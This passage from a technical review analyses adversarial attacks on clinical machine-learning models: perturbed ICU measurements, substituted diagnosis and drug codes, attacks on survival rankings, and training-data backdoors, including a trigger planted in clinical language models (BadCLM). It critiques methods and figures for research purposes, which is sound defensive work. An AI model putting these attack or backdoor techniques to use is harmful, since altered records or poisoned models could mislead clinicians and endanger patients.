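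Such a shift can also matter medically, depending on where it starts. Darmon and colleagues report that 16.6% of patients with a normal sodium of 138 to 142 died within 30 days, compared with 32.1% of those above 145 and up to 150. Raising a value of 142 by 3.75 moves a patient from the first group to the second. After adjustment for age, severity of illness and other factors, the higher group still had 1.34 times the hazard of death. Lowering a value of 138 by the same amount puts the patient in a group with a crude mortality of 22.2%, but the adjusted difference there was not statistically significant. These associations don't show that sodium itself caused the deaths, but they can justify a model's higher estimate when sodium rises from 142 to 146.

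The change in sodium is therefore small enough to be laboratory error, but it is doubtful that a patient with the altered value would be in the same condition. Even the comparison with laboratory error could be wrong, because Sun and colleagues pad the records before rescaling them. If the masking value was 0 and the software counted it as the lowest sodium reading, the range would be 0 to 150 and a change of 0.15 would be 22.5 mmol/L. They probably excluded the padding, but they don't specify this.

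### The susceptibility score

To compare measurements across patients, Sun and colleagues compute a susceptibility score for each cell of the grid:

susceptibility = (largest change in any patient) × (share of patients in whom the attack changes the cell)

Adding up the 48 hourly scores gives a total for each measurement. The table lists the five highest totals in each direction.

| Rank | Survival to death | Death to survival |
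|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sodium, 0.64 | Creatinine, 1.95 |
| 2 | Carbon dioxide pressure, 0.61 | Sodium, 1.48 |
| 3 | Bicarbonate, 0.57 | Lactate, 0.72 |
| 4 | Glucose, 0.51 | Bicarbonate, 0.56 |
| 5 | Creatinine, 0.46 | pH, 0.54 |

Sodium's lead in the first column is uncertain, because the gaps between the top three scores are smaller than the 0.13 the paper gives beside each one, apparently the spread over the five test sets. Sodium also ranks first only when the scores are totalled over all hours. In the final hour, carbon dioxide pressure, albumin and glucose were the most susceptible measurements, while sodium tended to be more susceptible earlier.

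One weakness of the formula is that it uses the largest change in any patient, so one unusual record can dominate the score. Suppose the attack changes a cell in 100 of 1,000 patients, by 0.05 each time. The score is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. If the change in just one of those patients is 0.40 instead, the score becomes 0.04, eight times as high, although the average change over all patients rises only from 0.0050 to 0.0054. Sun and colleagues also calculate this average but leave it out of the score.

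The other, more basic weakness is that larger changes raise the score, even though, as Sun and colleagues point out, an attack needs larger changes when a model is confident. If one model is misled when sodium changes by 0.05 and another only when it changes by 0.20, the second is harder to mislead, but its score for sodium is four times as high when the same share of patients is affected. This probably explains why the highest scores are in the direction that was harder to attack. The scores are more useful for comparing measurements within one column than for comparing columns or models.

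For one patient, the attack raised carbon dioxide and lowered sodium and creatinine, which made the network predict death. For another, it lowered carbon dioxide and raised sodium and creatinine, which made the network predict survival. The creatinine changes are surprising because creatinine usually rises when the kidneys fail. But low creatinine can also reflect muscle wasting, so the network may have learned a real pattern. A hospital would want to investigate this pattern before relying on the model.

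An overestimate of sodium between hours 38 and 44 pushed the prediction towards survival, but one at hour 48 pushed it towards death. The network may be responding more to a rise in sodium towards the end of the record than to the sodium level itself. Scores for single cells can't show which explanation is right.

### Later attacks on the same kind of data

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Susceptible Temporal Patterns Discovery for Electronic Health Records via Adversarial Attack*, present an attack called TSAttack. It uses the temporal structure of MIMIC-III records and then identifies susceptible patterns over time in a patient's record. They propose it as decision support for monitoring patients whose condition is changing, and report that it is more effective than earlier attacks.

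Wang, Tang and colleagues, in *RADAR*, tried to make altered records harder to detect. They took the processed data from Sun and colleagues, trained a similar LSTM and added a third term to the objective:

minimise (logit difference) + α × (size of the change) − β × N(x | x′, I)

N is the value at the original record x of a Gaussian curve centred on the altered record x′. It is highest when the two records are the same, so subtracting it favours altered records close to the original. Wang and colleagues say this term forces altered records to follow the same distribution as clean ones.

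The symbol I in the formula means that the curve has the same width in every direction and treats the cells as independent, so its value depends only on the sum of the squared changes. It does not reflect which values or combinations occur in real patients. The term is close to the squared penalty that Chen and colleagues had used and Sun and colleagues had dropped. With 912 cells, the curve's highest value is only about 10⁻³⁶⁴, which is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic. The program must therefore use the logarithm or a rescaled version, and the logarithm is the squared penalty plus a constant.

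The new term made the changes smaller. The table gives averages over successful attacks. The last column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the distribution of altered records differs from that of clean ones.

| Attack | L1 distance | Largest change | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on size | 3.672 | 0.427 | 6.521 |
| L1 penalty | 0.815 | 0.138 | 0.736 |
| L1 penalty and new term | 0.524 | 0.129 | 0.811 |
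| L-infinity penalty | 0.920 | 0.131 | 0.817 |
| L-infinity penalty and new term | 0.792 | 0.119 | 0.735 |

With the L1 penalty, the altered records were closer to their own originals (total change fell by 36%) but, as a group, less like clean records (the divergence rose). Both measures improved only with the L-infinity penalty. The comparison doesn't include an L1 attack with a larger α, so part of the gain may come from penalising change more heavily overall. Wang and colleagues found that their detector caught fewer of the enhanced attacks.

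The results also support the earlier study by Sun and colleagues. The average largest change was 0.138, close to the earlier 0.15, and most of the change again fell in recent hours. Both studies used the same data and similar networks, so their agreement can't show whether another hospital's records would give the same pattern.

### Values that are normal alone but not together

*Enforcing Fundamental Relations via Adversarial Attacks on Input Parameter Correlations* (Flek, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that keeps the distribution of each variable almost unchanged but deliberately breaks the correlations between variables. It picks some of a patient's variables at random, replaces each value with one drawn from that variable's distribution in the dataset, and queries the model. If the prediction hasn't changed, it draws again, up to 100 times. The attack needs the model's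 outputs and a dataset to draw from, but no gradients.

One of the six targets was a network that predicts death in intensive care from MIMIC-IV records. Its 153 inputs are 24-hour averages, drugs, diagnoses and basic facts about the patient, rather than an hourly sequence. The attack shuffled up to 33 continuous inputs, and the more it shuffled, the more predictions changed. Each variable's distribution stayed close to the original, particularly when the attack shuffled about half of the 33, but shuffling all of them removed the correlations among them.

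Every value in such a record comes from the normal spread of the data, so checking one variable at a time would find nothing wrong. But because the values are drawn independently, they can form impossible combinations, such as a diastolic blood pressure above the systolic one. The attack also does not limit how far each value may move. A patient with a dozen new values is in effect a different patient, and a changed prediction may be correct. The result is therefore a weak measure of how easily small changes mislead a mortality model. It is more informative about training, since the network's AUC improved when Flek and colleagues retrained it on a small sample of records plus shuffled ones with the correct labels.

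An attack described in *Shapes are not enough* (Bechtle, Flek and colleagues, 2026) preserves correlations between variables, but its published tests use simulated particle collisions. It generates several candidate changes for each variable in the direction that raises the model's loss, then chooses the one that least disturbs the variables' distributions and correlations. On Higgs boson data, it changed an average of 89% of a network's outputs. The method could in principle alter patient records too, but it preserves correlations across the whole dataset and not within each record, so a single patient's record could still contain an impossible combination of values.

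Sun and colleagues state that they did not enforce strict constraints on their attack, and three of their 19 variables show why this matters. The acidity of blood depends on the balance between bicarbonate and dissolved carbon dioxide, according to the Henderson–Hasselbalch equation of physiology:

pH = 6.1 + log₁₀( bicarbonate / (0.03 × carbon dioxide pressure) )

The Henderson-Hasselbalch equation gives a pH of 7.40 when bicarbonate is 24 mmol/L and carbon dioxide is 40 mmHg. If an attack raises carbon dioxide to 46 mmHg and leaves bicarbonate unchanged, the pH should fall to 7.34. If the record still shows 7.40, its three values can't occur together in blood. In the attack that changes the prediction from survival to death, carbon dioxide and bicarbonate rank second and third, while pH ranks only twelfth, with a score of 0.14. This suggests that many altered records violate the equation,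 although a ranking across all patients can't prove that any particular record does. Clean records also satisfy the equation only roughly, because filling gaps with averages mixes values from different hours.

Researchers can also start from changes that make clinical sense. *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (2026) describes a pilot study on a small heart dataset with 61 test patients. The study changes values by fixed amounts, such as 15 mmHg for blood pressure or 30 mg/dL for cholesterol, and checks whether the prediction responds as clinicians would expect. A filter excludes patients whose altered value would fall outside set limits, such as 80 to 220 mmHg for blood pressure. The filter never excluded any of the patients, so the pilot shows little about how well it works. Limits on single values would also fail to exclude the carbon dioxide example.

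### Choosing which tests to repeat

Sun and colleagues suggest that clinicians could run the model at the start of a patient's stay and use the scores to decide which laboratory tests to repeat and how often. Frequent testing is expensive, and they expect that testing insensitive measurements less often could save money without making the assessment less accurate. They did not test whether repeating the flagged measurements improves predictions or care.

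Because every record ends in row 48, the advice that recent values matter most is hard to apply on admission, when nobody knows when the record will end. Many of the cells also contain averages filled in where nobody took a measurement, so staff have no measurement to check when one of these cells has a high score.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) gives reason to doubt that a network's scores describe the patient at all. The researchers trained 15 recurrent networks to predict acute kidney injury from the records of 703,782 patients. The networks performed almost equally well, with a scaled area under the precision-recall curve between 34.59 and 36.61. The researchers then shifted the time of day in the records and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. These changes reversed many more decisions in one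 LSTM than in another that differed only in its random starting weights, and the reversed decisions were mostly for different patients or at different times.

These were broad changes to the records, not adversarial attacks, but they bear directly on susceptibility. If retraining the same network starting from new random weights changes which patients have fragile predictions, the fragility is not a property of those patients. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) reports a related result with data on credit, income and reoffending. Deliberately altering the model, without changing the person's data, could reverse the decision for almost any individual with minimal loss of performance.

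The best evidence on the other side is that Sun and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their analysis on five splits of the data. The training sets overlap heavily, since any two draw on three of the same five parts, but the results still suggest that the ranking of measurements over the whole population is fairly stable for this type of network and this hospital. But the kidney study concerns individual predictions, which a clinician would need when choosing tests for one patient. A reasonable minimum would be to compute the scores with several retrained networks and keep only the cells that all of them flag.

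The attack changes about 27 cells together, each in the most harmful direction, while a repeat test corrects only one value. Even a stable score would therefore not measure how useful a repeat test would be. A more relevant calculation would be to change that one value by its known laboratory error and check whether the prediction reverses.

Following the advice could do harm in the case of lactate. In patients whom the model expects to survive, lactate ranks sixteenth of 19, with a score of 0.08, so a hospital that followed the ranking would measure it less often in these patients. But a rising lactate level is a warning sign, and the score may be low only because gaps in the data were filled with averages, which removes most of a late rise from the network's input.

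## Altering diagnosis and drug codes

An attacker can change a lactate result by a hundredth of its range, but can edit a coded record only by adding, removing or swapping whole codes. A single code can greatly change the medical history that a record describes. Adding "heart attack", for example, makes it the record of someone with a damaged heart. Attacks on coded records therefore need different search methods from attacks on numeric values, and it is harder to show that the correct prediction has stayed the same.

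### Searching without small steps

Gradient methods rely on small steps. If a visit contains a code for valve disease, the network's input has a 1 in that position, and the gradient gives the effect of lowering it slightly, say to 0.99. But a code is either present or absent, so a real edit changes the 1 to 0, where the gradient may be quite different. An attacker can still use gradients to guess which codes matter most, but has to test actual edits to find out what they do.

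Testing every combination of replacements takes too long. If a patient has 85 codes and each has ten possible replacements, there are 850 ways to replace one code and more than three trillion ways to replace five. Most attacks are therefore greedy, meaning they make the best single edit, then the best second edit given the first, and so on.

When edits have diminishing returns, meaning that an edit never has more effect after other edits than it has alone, a standard theorem guarantees that greedy search achieves at least 63% of the best possible effect for the same number of edits. *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) bases its measure of how easily a classifier can be attacked on weak submodularity, a relaxed form of diminishing returns. *Towards Understanding the Robustness Against Evasion Attack on Categorical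 Data* (Bao, Han and colleagues) uses greedy exploration to certify that a model resists such edits.

Health records can violate the condition because they repeat codes. A patient with diabetes may have the same code in ten visits. Deleting one may not affect the prediction, while deleting all ten changes it. A greedy attack would gain nothing from the first deletion and try other changes instead, so its failure doesn't prove that the prediction is stable.

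### Attention as a guide for the attacker

*Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data* (An, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first attack on models that process a patient's visits over time. The method, LAVA, chooses a few codes to change using two sources of information from inside the model: a saliency map, which estimates how strongly each code affects the output, and the attention weights, which show the visits the model relies on. LAVA also aims to make the changes hard to detect.

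In models such as RETAIN, attention weights scale the contribution of every code in a visit. These weights are meant to explain predictions to doctors, but an attacker can also use them to find the visits where an edit will have the most effect.

LAVA lowered the area under the precision-recall curve of attention-based models from 0.5 to 0.08. Random scores give an area equal to the share of test patients who have the disease, so the attacked models did no better than guessing if that share was 8%, and worse if it was higher.

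### Replacing codes within a disease category

Ye and colleagues designed MedAttacker as a black-box attack, which works without the attention weights and gradients that LAVA uses. It first measures two effects, where F is the model's score:

contribution of visit t = F(visits 1 to t) − F(visits 1 to t − 1)

saliency of code c = F(record) − F(record without c)

The attack converts these measurements into probabilities. If three visits have contributions of 0.12, 0.06 and 0.02, it initially chooses them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. It picks a code within the chosen visit in the same way, then tries up to ten substitutes from the same disease category and keeps the one that changes the score most. After each round of edits, reinforcement learning raises the probability of choices that led to large changes. Because it chooses randomly, the attack may find pairs of edits that a greedy search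 would miss.

One formula in the paper selects the substitute code that raises the score most, which is correct only for patients the model predicts will stay healthy. For a patient with a high predicted risk, the attack must select the substitute that lowers the score most, as it does in the published example.

Ye and colleagues tested MedAttacker on insurance claims for heart failure, kidney disease and dementia. A quarter of the patients in each dataset had the disease. The attack could replace up to five codes and had access to 20 visits per patient, about half the average. The table gives success rates for three models, followed by averages for MedAttacker, random replacements and PWWS, a greedy attack on text classifiers that the researchers adapted to health records.

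| | Heart failure | Kidney disease | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| RETAIN | 8.98% | 8.84% | 14.68% |
| SAnD | 3.46% | 12.93% | 4.40% |
| HiTANet | 23.05% | 21.89% | 26.83% |
| MedAttacker, average | 11.83% | 14.55% | 15.30% |
| Random, average | 0.99% | 1.25% | 1.21% |
| PWWS, average | 10.52% | 14.33% | 14.91% |

These percentages are shares of the whole test set, including patients the model had already misclassified, whom the attack therefore left alone. They equal the loss of accuracy in percentage points. The share of correct predictions that the attack reversed is higher. If a model classified 80% of patients correctly, a success rate of 11.83% would mean the attack reversed 14.8% of its correct predictions.

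The large gap between MedAttacker and random replacement shows that the choice of codes matters a great deal. MedAttacker and PWWS performed similarly. On kidney disease, MedAttacker misled the models for an average of 245.3 of 1,686 patients and PWWS for 241.7, and PWWS did better in three of the nine pairings of model and disease. Both methods test substitutes and keep the best one. Removing this step from MedAttacker lowered its success rate against HiTANet on heart failure from 23.05% to 18.02%, the largest drop among the three parts tested. Choosing codes without first choosing a visit lowered the rate to 20.83%, and starting from equal probabilities instead of measured ones lowered it to 22.19%.

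Giving the attack access to more of the record helped slightly more than allowing more replacements. The success rate against HiTANet rose to 30.52% when the attack could make 15 replacements instead of five, and to 31.33% when it could make only five but had access to 40 visits.

MedAttacker also beat LAVA on dementia (14.68% to 11.39%), although LAVA could use RETAIN's gradients. LAVA was ahead on heart failure (12.34% to 8.98%) and kidney disease (10.85% to 8.84%). MedAttacker may have done better on dementia because it measures the effect of each whole replacement, whereas gradients describe only tiny changes. Ye and colleagues suggest instead that the smaller dementia dataset led to inaccurate gradients, but this is less likely because backpropagation computes the exact gradient of a trained network, however little data it was trained on.

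### A heart-failure score that fell from 0.70 to 0.33

One published example shows what these edits look like. The patient's record has 23 diagnosis codes in six visits, and HiTANet gave it a heart-failure score of 0.70. MedAttacker replaced three codes:

| Visit | Original code | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 305.00, alcohol abuse | 303.93, alcohol dependence in remission |
| 5 | 724.2, low back pain | 723.8, a neck pain syndrome |
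| 5 | 496, chronic airway obstruction | 491.8, other chronic bronchitis |

The score fell to 0.33, below the threshold. The corresponding odds of heart failure fell from 2.33 to 0.49, so the three replacements together divided them by almost five.

A change of that size is hard to justify medically. Whether a patient's pain is in the back or the neck has little to do with the heart. Chronic airway obstruction and chronic bronchitis overlap so much that two doctors might choose different codes for the same patient. The alcohol codes do differ, but a history of dependence hardly suggests a healthier heart than a history of abuse. Ye and colleagues describe all three original diagnoses as closely related to heart failure, which is doubtful for back pain. If replacing the back pain code contributed to the drop, the model had learned something medically false.

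The altered record is not perfectly consistent, because the patient appears to be in remission before visits 3 and 4, which still list alcohol abuse. A relapse would explain this, and a reader might not question it. The record is also short, with only 23 codes. Patients in this dataset average 39 visits with about four codes each, and three edits would probably have less effect on a record with about 160 codes.

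Grouping diagnosis codes into categories during preprocessing could block all three edits. MedAttacker replaces a code with another from the same category of a standard grouping tool, so a model given only the categories would receive the same input. The original RETAIN model used codes grouped in this way, but the versions that Ye and colleagues attacked used thousands of separate codes. However, grouping also hides differences that matter, and an attacker could respond by choosing substitutes from other categories.

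### The advice to use transformers

Ye and colleagues recommend transformers as building blocks for more robust models. Attack success rates on heart failure and dementia were below 5% for SAnD, a transformer, compared with 8.98% and 14.68% for RETAIN, a recurrent network. They argue that a recurrent network is more vulnerable because it processes visits one after another, so an error in one can build up over later ones, while a transformer processes all visits in parallel.

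Their results don't support this advice. On kidney disease, attacks succeeded more often against SAnD (12.93%) than against RETAIN (8.84%). HiTANet also uses a transformer, and attacks on it had by far the highest success rate on every dataset, never below 21%. If parallel processing protected a model, it should have protected HiTANet too.

SAnD's low figures may have a cause other than its architecture. A poor model can look robust, and the paper does not give the models' accuracy on unaltered records. A model that predicted "no disease" for everyone would be right for 75% of patients in these datasets, and no edit could change its output. SAnD may have behaved more like such a model on heart failure and dementia than on kidney disease. Even random replacements changed its prediction for 32 patients in the kidney data, but for only seven in the heart-failure data and ten in the dementia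 data. A fair comparison would first match the models for accuracy and train each several times.

### When any code is allowed

MedAttacker has lower success rates than attacks that may use any code. *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs* (Bao, Han and colleagues, 2022) presents FEAT, an attack with no medical rules. One target was an LSTM that predicts heart failure from patients' visits, using data with 7,314 patients and 4,130 diagnosis codes. With at most six changes per record, FEAT succeeded for 94% of test patients.

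FEAT first uses gradients to shortlist the most influential positions in the record. It then treats each position as a slot machine with an unknown payout and chooses the one with the highest value of

average gain + √(a × variance × log t / n) + log t / n

Here t is the number of rounds so far, n is how often the attack has tried this position, and a sets how much it explores. The first term favours positions where edits have already worked. The other two shrink as n grows, so they favour positions the attack has rarely tried. FEAT recomputes the shortlist after every few edits, because the effect of one edit depends on the others.

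This makes the search fast. FEAT needed 20 queries and about a third of a second per patient, while an exhaustive greedy search took 58,000 queries and eight minutes, and succeeded for only 84% of patients. But three other methods also reached 94%, including a version of FEAT that uses no gradients and needs about 7,100 queries. A better search therefore mainly saves time when an attack may use any code.

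Access to the model therefore can't explain why FEAT succeeded so much more often than MedAttacker. The two studies differ in their models, data and number of permitted changes, but the most obvious difference is that MedAttacker has to stay within a disease category. An attack without this limit can put a serious heart condition in a healthy patient's record, and a prediction of heart failure would then be reasonable. The 94% shows how few codes determine the output, but it doesn't measure how often the output is unreasonable.

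### Reversing the ranking of a whole cohort

MedAttacker and FEAT try to reverse a yes-or-no prediction. *SurvAttack* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues, 2024) attacks survival models, which predict when an event will happen. Its data are the records of 77,809 patients of a university medical centre, and the event is acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. If a hospital used such a model to decide who needs attention first, an attack on the ranking could put stable patients ahead of urgent ones.

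SurvAttack can remove, replace or add codes for diagnoses and drugs. It takes new codes from a list of "synonyms" for a code already in the record. A synonym must belong to the same group in the official classification and appear with the original code more than 75% of the time. The second rule excludes pairs such as type 1 and type 2 diabetes, which share a group but almost never occur in the same patient.

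The rule makes an added code plausible, but it creates another problem because the code adds information to the record. Words or codes that can replace each other usually don't occur together often. A patient with two related heart diagnoses, for example, has two problems, so the second diagnosis is not redundant.

To limit the total change, SurvAttack uses a second network that turns each record into a vector. The cosine similarity between the original and altered vectors must be at least 0.90, where 1 means they point in the same direction. This is more informative than counting edits, because some codes matter far more than others. But the researchers originally trained that network to predict survival, so it measures how similar records are for predicting survival. A value of 0.90 has no direct clinical meaning, and the paper reports no check by clinicians.

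The attack ranks possible edits by a combined score:

score = change in predicted time × e^(λ × similarity)

The constant λ sets how much weight similarity gets in an edit's score. With λ at 10, suppose one edit delays the predicted kidney injury by 0.5 with a similarity of 0.95, and another delays it by 0.4 with a similarity of 0.99. The second edit ranks higher because its extra similarity multiplies its score by e^0.4, or about 1.5. The attack then goes down the list, keeping each edit that moves the prediction toward the target, and stops when it reaches the target or when the similarity falls below 0.90.

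The attack on a whole cohort first lowers the predicted times of all censored patients, whose records end before any kidney injury was seen. It then raises the predicted times of patients with an observed injury above those of the censored patients. Among the patients with an observed injury, it tries to give the longest predicted times to those who were injured soonest. The paper describes going through these patients in ascending order of true time and giving each a longer predicted time than the last. That would rank them correctly, so the attack must actually go through them in descending order.

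Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues ran the attack on data from 3,549 patients, of whom 565 had an observed kidney injury. The table shows the C-index of DeepSurv, the model whose ranking worsened most.

| Records altered | C-index |
|---|---|
| None | 0.693 |
| Censored patients only | 0.206 |
| Patients with observed injury only | 0.089 |
| All patients | 0.057 |

The fall from 0.693 to 0.057 is about 64 points on a scale from 0 to 100, or a relative reduction of 92%, though the paper calls it a reduction of 63.56%. Altering only the records of the 565 patients with an observed injury, 16% of the cohort, caused most of the fall. This is possible because every comparable pair includes at least one of these patients.

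A C-index of 0.057 is much worse than guessing, which gives 0.5. Reversing the attacked ranking would give a C-index of about 0.94, far better than DeepSurv achieved on clean records. This is because the attacker used the patients' true outcomes to decide which way to push each prediction. Exactly reversing DeepSurv's original ranking, without knowing any outcomes, would give a C-index of about 0.31.

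Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues suggest that a real attacker might learn from early medical judgement or an earlier analysis which patients are urgent. That would be much less precise than knowing the dates of future kidney injuries, so the result is better read as a stress test of how far the predictions can move in a chosen direction.

The attack was also much less effective at reversing the order among patients with an observed injury. When the cohort contained only these patients, DeepSurv's C-index fell from 0.550 to 0.413, just below chance, and CoxCC's fell from 0.549 to 0.455. For the other two models, N-MTLR and DeepHit, the published columns seem to be in a different order. Correcting this makes the baselines consistent and gives 0.393 and 0.481 for the same test. The fall to 0.057 therefore came mostly from pairs in which one patient was censored. The 565 patients with an observed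 injury form about 159,000 pairs with one another, but up to 1.7 million with censored patients.

In one patient's record, which had 44 codes over five visits, SurvAttack removed two codes, replaced four and added five while keeping the similarity at 0.96. Eleven edits to 44 codes is a lot for an attack meant to be subtle. The predicted time to kidney injury fell from 6.03 to 4.32, while the true time was 6.86. This shift of 1.71 is smaller than the model's average error of 1.83 on clean records, but it can still move a patient past many others in a ranking.

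Over half of all edits were in the last visit, and Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues conclude that this visit matters most to the models. But in the example record, the last visit held 34 of the 44 codes. If other patients' records are similar, the attack may have edited the last visit most because it had the most codes.

### When a prediction ought to change

Wiedeman and Wang define an adversarial change as one that leaves the meaning of the input intact. The code SurvAttack adds most often, for a heart attack, hardly fits that definition. It appeared in 12.4% of attacks. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues explain its influence by citing evidence that people who have had a heart attack face 2.6 times the risk of acute kidney injury. If that is so, a model should predict earlier kidney injury when the code appears, because adding the code changes the meaning of the record.

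However, SurvAttack adds a code only when the record already contains a related one, so the patient probably has another heart condition and the addition is less drastic than it sounds. A false entry also doesn't change the patient's health or damage their kidneys, so the new prediction is wrong for that patient, and the hospital may act on it.

That harm can occur even when the model isn't at fault, because a perfect doctor who trusted the false record would make the same mistake. The remedy is then to protect or verify the record, since retraining couldn't help. A model is at fault when its output changes more than the new information justifies. Suppose a patient has a 5% risk of kidney injury. If adding a heart attack to the record raises the model's estimate to 13%, the change matches the cited evidence. If the estimate rises to 40%, the change is too large, and retraining might help.

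By this standard, the three replacements in the heart-failure record are stronger evidence against a model than the much larger effect on DeepSurv, because little in them justified a fivefold drop in the odds. Most published success rates can't be separated into justified and unjustified changes, because they count every changed prediction equally. Han and colleagues had clinicians compare the original and altered heart tracings, and a similar test would work here. Doctors could estimate the risk from each version of a record without knowing which was genuine, and researchers could then count only the cases where the model's estimate moved much further than the doctors' did.

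Codes in the same category are not always interchangeable. A category can contain both a mild and a severe form of a disease, or a current and a past one. The same is true of drug codes. In the SurvAttack example, the attack replaced a barbiturate with a benzodiazepine. Both are sedatives, but a doctor may have had a particular reason to choose one over the other.

Removing a diagnosis code leaves the record ambiguous. The patient may not have the disease, or nobody may have entered the code at that visit. Hypertension was the second most frequently removed diagnosis in SurvAttack. Deleting its code should barely change a good model's prediction if the record still lists blood-pressure drugs, but if the code was the only sign of the disease, the model cannot infer the diagnosis from the rest of the record.

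### Foundation models for health records

Searches of research papers from 2025 and 2026 found no attack that alters the codes read by a foundation model for structured health records. The security studies they found were about privacy, specifically whether such a model has memorised data about the patients in its training set and might reveal something about them.

Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, tested EHRMamba2, a model trained on the public MIMIC-IV records. They gave it part of a patient's record, without any codes that pointed directly to a sensitive diagnosis, and checked whether it predicted that diagnosis. Its AUC was between 0.55 and 0.62 with only age, sex and similar facts, and between 0.72 and 0.75 with the first 50 codes. This improvement does not necessarily mean that the model remembers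 the patient, because any good risk model would predict better with more information.

One of Tonekaboni and colleagues' cases is also relevant to altered records. The record described a 48-year-old with a history of falls who was sent to the emergency department and soon discharged. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of the futures it generated. They flagged the case because they saw nothing in the record to support the diagnosis. Heavy drinking causes falls, so the model may have learned a general pattern. Either way, a few ordinary codes were enough to produce a stigmatising prediction, and someone could add such codes on purpose.

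Other privacy studies have had mixed or reassuring results. *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* found no evidence that its attacks could reliably reconstruct individual patients, although the model retained weak traces of random labels the researchers had planted in the training data.

 The authors of that 2026 audit caution that this does not establish a leak of clinical information from the original model.

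None of this measures how stable the predictions are when someone edits a record, but the models' design suggests which edits might mislead them. According to *Hierarchical Modeling of ICD Codes in EHR Foundation Models* (2026), transformer models for health records have generally treated each diagnosis code as a separate symbol, so a model has to learn from its training data that chronic bronchitis and chronic airway obstruction are related. With millions of patients, it probably learns such relationships for common codes, but it may still be vulnerable to changes involving rare ones. MedAttacker's method of trying several substitutes would be well suited to finding those vulnerabilities.

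Models that simulate a patient's future, such as Comet, would be harder to attack through their outputs alone, because their risk estimates contain random error. Suppose an attacker wants to detect an edit that changes an estimated risk of about 15% by two percentage points. The attacker would need roughly 2,500 independent simulations of each version of the record before the difference was twice its typical random error. An attacker who could read the model's probabilities directly, or repeat the same random choices for both versions, would need far fewer.

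## Altered training data and misleading explanations

The attacks on vital signs and diagnosis codes leave the model as it is and search for a new change to each patient's record. An attacker who can alter the training data doesn't need that search. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a pattern, called the trigger, to some of the training records and changes their labels. A model trained on this data learns to link the trigger to the false label, along with the real patterns in the data. It then gives that label to later records that contain the trigger, whatever the patient's condition.

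A backdoored model makes ordinary predictions on records without the trigger, so the hospital's usual test on clean data won't reveal the backdoor. Experiments on backdoors therefore need to report both the attack's success rate on records with the trigger and the model's performance on records without it.

### Missing values as a trigger

*Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models* (Joe, Park and colleagues, 2022) compares two backdoors for models that predict death in intensive care. The older one, which Joe and others published in 2021, hides the trigger in small changes to the measured values. With under 5% of the MIMIC-III training data altered, it succeeded 97% of the time on average against logistic regression, a multilayer perceptron (a network of fully connected layers) and an LSTM.

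That trigger is limited because its noise can only go into cells that contain values, and on average 57% of the cells in these records are empty. In a grid of 48 hours and 17 variables, that leaves about 350 of 816 cells. The noise also varies from record to record, so a model needs more examples to learn it.

The 2022 trigger is a pattern of missing values. Joe and colleagues prepared their data as Harutyunyan and colleagues do, marking each of the 816 cells as measured or missing. The trigger is one fixed arrangement of these markers. A generative network trained on the gaps in clean records produced it, and it looks typical of intensive care.

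Checks on the values can easily miss a deleted measurement, because the software fills the empty cell the same way it fills gaps in every other record. Every value is then either genuine or produced by the normal filling rule, so limits on single values don't reveal the deletion.

The new trigger also needed far fewer altered records. Against a linear model, it reached 98% success with 0.4% of the training data altered, while the older one needed 3%. With 1% altered, the success rate was 98.5%. With 2% altered, the area under the precision-recall curve on triggered records fell by up to 0.45, to below the 0.115 expected from random scoring, which means the model tended to rank patients who died below those who survived. Ranking every death below every survivor would give an area of about 0.06.

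On clean records, the area fell by about 0.01 on average. The drop was larger when the planted answer was "survival" and 5% of the training records were altered. Only 13.5% of the training records end in death, so relabelling 5% of the records from death to survival removes 37% of the deaths the model could learn from, while relabelling 0.4% removes only 3%.

Joe and colleagues also aimed a backdoor at patients who weigh more than 80 kg. At first, the trigger affected lighter patients too, and it became more selective only after they changed the training data further.

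Joe and colleagues concede that the attack may work poorly on a model that doesn't read the markers. Sun and colleagues' network is one such model. But leaving the markers out also discards the information the gaps give about a patient's condition.

The trigger is also large. If the trigger and a patient's record each have 43% of their cells filled, in unrelated positions, they differ in about 400 cells. Real patterns overlap more, but an attacker would probably still have to delete or invent hundreds of entries, whereas Sun and colleagues changed about 27.

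Joe and colleagues conclude that manual inspection is very unlikely to find the trigger, but they base this on a calculation, not a test with human inspectors. They measured the similarity between pairs of gap patterns. Half of the clean pairs exceeded a certain level of similarity, and 45% of the pairs that combined a clean pattern with a generated one exceeded the same level. Each altered record therefore looks fairly normal by itself. But all the altered records share the same 816 markers, so a search for exact repeats in the training data should find them.

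### Language models trained on altered notes

Lyu, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *BadCLM*, planted a backdoor in four language models that predict death in hospital from the free-text clinical notes in MIMIC-III. The trigger, a short string of letters in the note, worked in 88% to 91% of cases. On clean notes, the AUC changed by at most 0.03, and for one model it rose. Lyu and colleagues changed the training procedure as well as the data, so that parts of the attention mechanism would focus on the trigger. An attacker would therefore have to train the model and then get a hospital to use it.

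The success rate is less impressive when the planted answer is "survival". Of the 3,107 test cases, 359 end in death, so always predicting survival would be 88.4% accurate. One of the models with a backdoor was 89.5% accurate on clean notes, which suggests that it misses many deaths even without the trigger. Its 90% success rate includes those deaths. The same rate is better evidence that the trigger works when the planted answer is "death", because the model probably seldom predicts death for a survivor without the trigger.

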